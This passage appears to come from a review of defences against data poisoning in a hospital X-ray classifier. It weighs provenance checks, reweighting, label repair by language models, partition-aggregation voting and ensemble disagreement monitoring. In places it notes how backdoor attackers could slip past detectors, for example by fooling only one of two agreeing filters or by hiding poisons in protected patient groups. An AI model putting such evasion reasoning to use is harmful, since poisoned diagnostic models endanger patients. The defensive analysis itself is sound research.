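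The two detectors' mistakes are unlikely to be independent. Both may flag the record of a patient with a rare disease for the same reason. If the second detector flagged 40% of the genuine records that the first had flagged, 21,600 genuine records would still be flagged, or 89 per poisoned record. It would make more sense to pair detectors that use different evidence, such as an outlier score and SAGE's comparison with confirmed poisoned records.

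Tamang's rule flags a record only when clustering and the spectral score agree. In one run on small but real chest X-rays, it missed more than a third of the poisoned records that clustering alone had found. Requiring agreement also helps the attacker, who has to fool only one of the two detectors. Flagging a record when either detector does would remove that advantage, but would nearly double the false positives if the detectors' mistakes were independent.

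### Checking where a record came from

The hospital can also compare a training record with its source. A program calculates a checksum for the training copy and for the original in the imaging archive, then compares the two. A checksum is a short code that changes if any part of a file changes, so if the developers resized the images, the program must first resize the original the same way. It can check all million records. The hospital can then look for a matching appointment, scanner log and radiologist's report, and check the access logs to see who added or changed the record.

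A provenance check is useful for flagged records because its result does not depend on how unusual the patient is. An X-ray of mirrored organs passes like any other if the files match. However, films transferred from another hospital or scanned from old archives may have incomplete histories, and patients with rare diseases are often referred between hospitals. A missing log therefore justifies reviewing a record but is a poor reason to delete it.

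Access logs are weaker evidence than checksums. Abtahi and colleagues point out that radiology technicians, data analysts and research coordinators all have routine access to the data, so an attacker's entries may look like ordinary work. A batch of 250 X-rays from one account with no matching appointments would still stand out. Checking for matching appointments would not catch the recruits with scripted symptoms whom Abtahi and colleagues describe, because their appointments are real. An insider who can edit the archive would also go undetected, unless the hospital stores earlier checksums where that person cannot reach them.

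Researchers recommend such checks more often than they test them. *Unleashing the potential of prompt engineering for large language models* names provenance (a record of where data came from) and cross-source verification as ways to keep malicious samples out of training data. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Data Security in Large Language Models*, list provenance and traceability among the areas that need more research. Abtahi and colleagues make provenance the main defence in their transplant scenario but did not test it. They also note that hospital image archives often lack provenance tracking.

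### Separate cut-offs and lower weights

The usual filter already has a separate cut-off for each label. A hospital could also set one for each patient group, so that the filter flags, for example, 1% of every group. In the invented case where a filter deleted the records of 800 of 2,000 patients with a rare disease, this would limit the loss to 20.

An attacker could then hide poisons in the protected group. If 250 poisons imitated those 2,000 patients, the filter would flag 1% of 2,250 records, or about 22. At least 228 poisons would remain even if the filter ranked every poison as more suspicious than any real record. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tried to combine filtering with help for small groups, but this failed on photographs because their filter could not separate poisons from the small groups' images well enough. Group cut-offs also require the hospital to know who belongs to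 each group, and none of the studies described here tested them on clinical data.

Another compromise is to keep every flagged record but make it count for less. Training normally minimises the sum of the losses on all records. With weights, it minimises

Σ w_i × loss_i,

where w_i is 1 for an ordinary record, 0 for a deleted one and something in between for a suspect one.

A useful weight is hard to choose. Setting it to the probability that the record is genuine gives almost no protection, because at 219 genuine records per poison that weight is 0.995. With a weight of 0.1, the 246 flagged poisons would count as about 25 records, but the 800 flagged cases of the rare disease would count as only 80, which is little better than deleting them. A weight of 0.5 would keep the equivalent of 400 of those cases, but also 123 of the poisons.

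Giving flagged records a low weight is less safe than the weight suggests. A network trains on each record many times, and no genuine record contradicts the trigger, so it might still learn the backdoor. An attacker could also compensate by adding more poisoned records. MW-Net, which learns the weights from a small trusted set, handled false labels well in Zeng and colleagues' test on non-clinical photographs, as long as the trusted set contained no poisoned records.

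### Repairing the record

If someone has changed only the label, the image is still useful, and the hospital can restore the correct label instead of deleting the record. Correcting the label could also weaken a backdoor. If an X-ray shows pneumonia and contains the attacker's trigger, restoring its "pneumonia" label would help train the classifier to ignore the trigger.

In *Adaptive and Robust Data Poisoning Detection and Sanitization in Wearable IoT Systems*, Mithsara, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could correct false labels. The data came from phones and smartwatches that recorded volunteers' movements, with labels such as "sitting" or "jogging". The researchers changed the labels on short stretches of readings. They then asked each model to act as an expert, reason step by step, decide whether the label fitted the readings and suggest a better one if it did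 not. The table shows the share of detected false labels that each model corrected on three public datasets.

| Model | Examples given | MotionSense | HHAR | WISDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | None | 20% | 28% | 13% |
| Gemini | None | 26% | 32% | 16% |
| GPT-4 | None | 97% | 90% | 83% |
| GPT-3.5 | One per activity | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Gemini | One per activity | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4 | One per activity | 100% | 100% | 100% |

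With three examples per activity, all three models scored 100% on every dataset. The summary scores seem slightly too high, because the detailed results for one example per activity show both GPT-4 and Gemini relabelling a climb upstairs as "walking". The test was also small, with about 30 combinations of true and false labels per dataset. But these models are old, and current ones might need fewer examples.

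A simple nearest-neighbour classifier, trained on about 245,000 labelled readings, matched the language models on two of the datasets, where it scored 100%, but it scored only 63% on WISDM. It took about a hundredth of a second per case, while GPT-4 took 12 to 25 seconds. Sending readings to an outside company's model also creates a privacy risk, which would be more serious for X-rays.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns genuine records that are wrongly flagged. Mithsara and colleagues define a score for these, the share that the model leaves unchanged, but they never measured it because every record in the language-model tests was poisoned. A model that called every label false would therefore have had perfect detection. GPT-3.5 without examples came close to this on MotionSense, where it rejected 90% of the false labels but corrected only a fifth of those.

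Their formula for the number of bad records left after repair shows why the missing score matters:

bad records = missed poisons + (1 − r_p) × detected poisons + (1 − r_g) × flagged genuine records.

Here r_p is the share of detected poisons that the model repairs correctly, and r_g is the share of flagged genuine records that it leaves alone. If both are 97% in the X-ray pool, the result is 4 + 7 + 1,620, or about 1,630 bad records, up from 250 before the repair. For repair to reduce the number, r_g would have to exceed about 99.6%. Accidental false labels are less dangerous than a coordinated attack, but if the model wrongly changed mainly rare diagnoses, the classifier would learn to miss those diseases. In that case, deleting the records would be safer.

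Restoring the original image and label from the hospital's archive avoids this guesswork, but does not help if the archive is corrupt. Relabelling does not fix a clean-label poison, because its label is already correct.

### Voting among models trained on separate records

The options so far all depend on a detector. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) avoids the need for one by letting each record influence only one of many models.

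1. Choose a number of parts, k. Use a fixed rule to assign each record to a part from its own contents alone, for example from the sum of its pixel values.
2. Train a separate model on each part, in a way that always gives the same model from the same records.
3. Have all k models classify each new case, and use the answer with the most votes.

Adding or removing one record changes one part and therefore at most one vote. Moving a vote from the winner to the runner-up narrows the gap between them by two. The result therefore cannot change as long as the number of records added or removed is no more than

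ρ = ⌊(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2⌋,

with a small adjustment for ties. If 800 of 1,000 models vote "pneumonia" and 200 vote "no finding", ρ is about 300. Altering an existing record counts as two changes, because it amounts to removing one record and adding another. The hospital can calculate ρ for every prediction without knowing which records are poisoned.

Up to ρ poisons therefore do no harm to any single prediction, which is another reason the total harm is not the sum of each poison's harm. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) explains that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data. But the guarantee is only that the poisons have not changed the prediction, which may still be wrong.

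Even a unanimous vote among k models can tolerate only k/2 changes. Withstanding 250 added poisoned X-rays would take at least 500 models, each trained on about 2,000 of the million X-rays. If the attacker altered existing X-rays instead, it would take 1,000 models, each trained on about 1,000.

Levine and Feizi found on ordinary image benchmarks that small training sets produce weak models. The last column below gives the number of changes the vote could withstand while still classifying at least half of the test images correctly.

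| Dataset | Models | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (60,000) | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits (60,000) | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Road signs (39,209) | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Road signs (39,209) | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000) | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000) | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
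| CIFAR-10 (50,000) | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | – |

Single networks reached about 95% in the other CIFAR-10 experiments described earlier, so even the 50-model version loses about 25 points of accuracy to withstand nine changes. X-rays vary more than handwritten digits, and a hospital would be very unlikely to accept a loss that large.

A second version works much better when the attacker can change only labels. All the models share a representation learned from every image without labels, and only the labels are divided among them. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, the vote was 89.0% accurate and tolerated 392 flipped labels. This version gives no guarantee against altered images, so it would suit a hospital that trusts its image archive but not its label file.

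Training many networks need not take longer than training one. Wang and Feizi used 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, and made each network narrower as the number of networks grew. Training 16 networks took 2.9 hours in total, compared with 5.3 hours for one large network, though classifying new images took about six to eight times as long. But 16 models can withstand at most eight changes.

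*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a model needs n records to learn a task and the dataset contains N, no defence can withstand many more than N/n poisons. If this is right, voting is close to the best possible defence when it uses the most data-efficient models. Suppose a classifier needs 100 cases to recognise a disease that affects 0.2% of patients. It then needs about 50,000 records, so a defence using a pool of a million could withstand only about 20 poisons for that disease, give or take a constant factor.

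### Rare diseases when the data are split

Splitting the data works poorly for small groups. If the pool contains 100 patients with mirrored organs and the hospital trains 1,000 models on separate parts of it, at least 900 of the models are trained without any such patient. When a disease has a single example in the dataset, only one model learns from it and the other 999 can outvote that model, so splitting can do as much harm for that disease as deleting the record. If all the models agreed on a wrong answer, that answer would still come with a strong guarantee.

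The closest measurements come from PATE, a privacy method in which models trained on separate parts of the data vote, with some random noise added. *DP-SGD vs PATE* (2021) finds that using several models instead of one often helped under-represented groups, but beyond about ten models, accuracy for those groups stopped improving and then fell significantly. *On the Fairness Impacts of Private Ensembles Models* (2023) also finds that the number of models directly affects how unequal accuracy is across groups. The added noise probably causes some of this, and neither finding comes from hospital records.

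A recent result suggests that so much splitting may be unnecessary. Levine and Feizi's guarantee assumes that a single false label can always change a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many flipped labels it takes to change each model's vote, and from that the fewest that would change the overall result. On CIFAR-10, the vote of ten models withstood a median of 219 flipped labels, while that of 1,000 models withstood 173. In several tests, one model trained on all the data had better guaranteed accuracy than the vote.

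With ten models, each would train on records from about ten of the 100 patients with mirrored organs, which is much better than training on none. But the method covers only flipped labels, and its main calculations are exact only for infinitely wide networks. Mohgaonkar and colleagues tested it on photographs and handwritten digits.

*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) works without splitting the data. At each training step, it calculates a range that contains every parameter value an attacker could have produced. It then calculates the lowest accuracy possible within the final range. Mohgaonkar and colleagues criticise an existing method of this kind because its guarantees can become too loose to be useful after only a few training steps.

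For language models, certified defenses cover far fewer poisoned examples than a realistic attack would use. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) certifies more than 90% of outputs in one test, but only against nine poisoned examples.

A hospital group could also split the pool by hospital and train one model for each of its 50 members. An insider at one hospital would then control only one vote, whether they added 250 poisoned records or 20,000. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the guarantee to data whose records depend on one another, provided that changing one item cannot move another into a different part. Treating each hospital's whole collection as one item would meet that condition. Splitting by hospital also fits the advice in *Federated Analysis for Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing*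 to limit how much any one contributor can affect a shared model.

Splitting by hospital has two weaknesses. Recruits with scripted symptoms could visit clinics across the network and influence many votes. If one children's hospital treats nearly all the patients with a childhood disease, the other 49 models will outvote the only one that can detect it. Clinical tests of related ideas have used cruder attacks. *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation* compares ways of combining several sites' updates on MRI and CT scans, but the poison is random noise blended into one site's images, with no hidden trigger.

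### Monitoring for disagreement between models

Abtahi and colleagues propose watching for signs of poisoning after the model is in use. Their framework, MEDLEY (Medical Ensemble Diagnostic system with Leveraged Diversity), runs several different models on the same case and shows clinicians where the models disagree, instead of combining their answers into one. For the pneumonia classifier, the set would include the current version, the two before it and models from other vendors. Radiologists would review cases where the current version disagrees with the older ones about a particular group of patients.

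Some disagreement among the models is normal, so the hospital would first measure the usual rate, then look for a sudden rise in one patient group or around one kind of decision. If all the current models agree with one another but differ from the older versions, medical practice may simply have changed. If one vendor's model differs from all the rest, it may be poisoned.

MEDLEY removes no training records, so its false alarms take up staff time but leave the rare cases in place. However, patients could be harmed before anyone noticed a pattern. The approach also depends on the models being trained on different data. If they all trained on the same million X-rays, they could learn the same backdoor and give the same wrong answer. A backdoor would cause no disagreement until somebody used the trigger, and an attacker who used it rarely might never produce a visible pattern.

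Small groups are difficult here too. If a hospital X-rays 50 patients with an uncommon condition each year and the models normally disagree on 4% of cases, it should expect two disagreements a year, but four or more would occur by chance about one year in seven.

Abtahi and colleagues mark all their MEDLEY configurations as "unvalidated" and have not assessed what they would cost to run or how many alerts they would produce. They present the framework as an idea for future trials and say it is not ready for hospital use.
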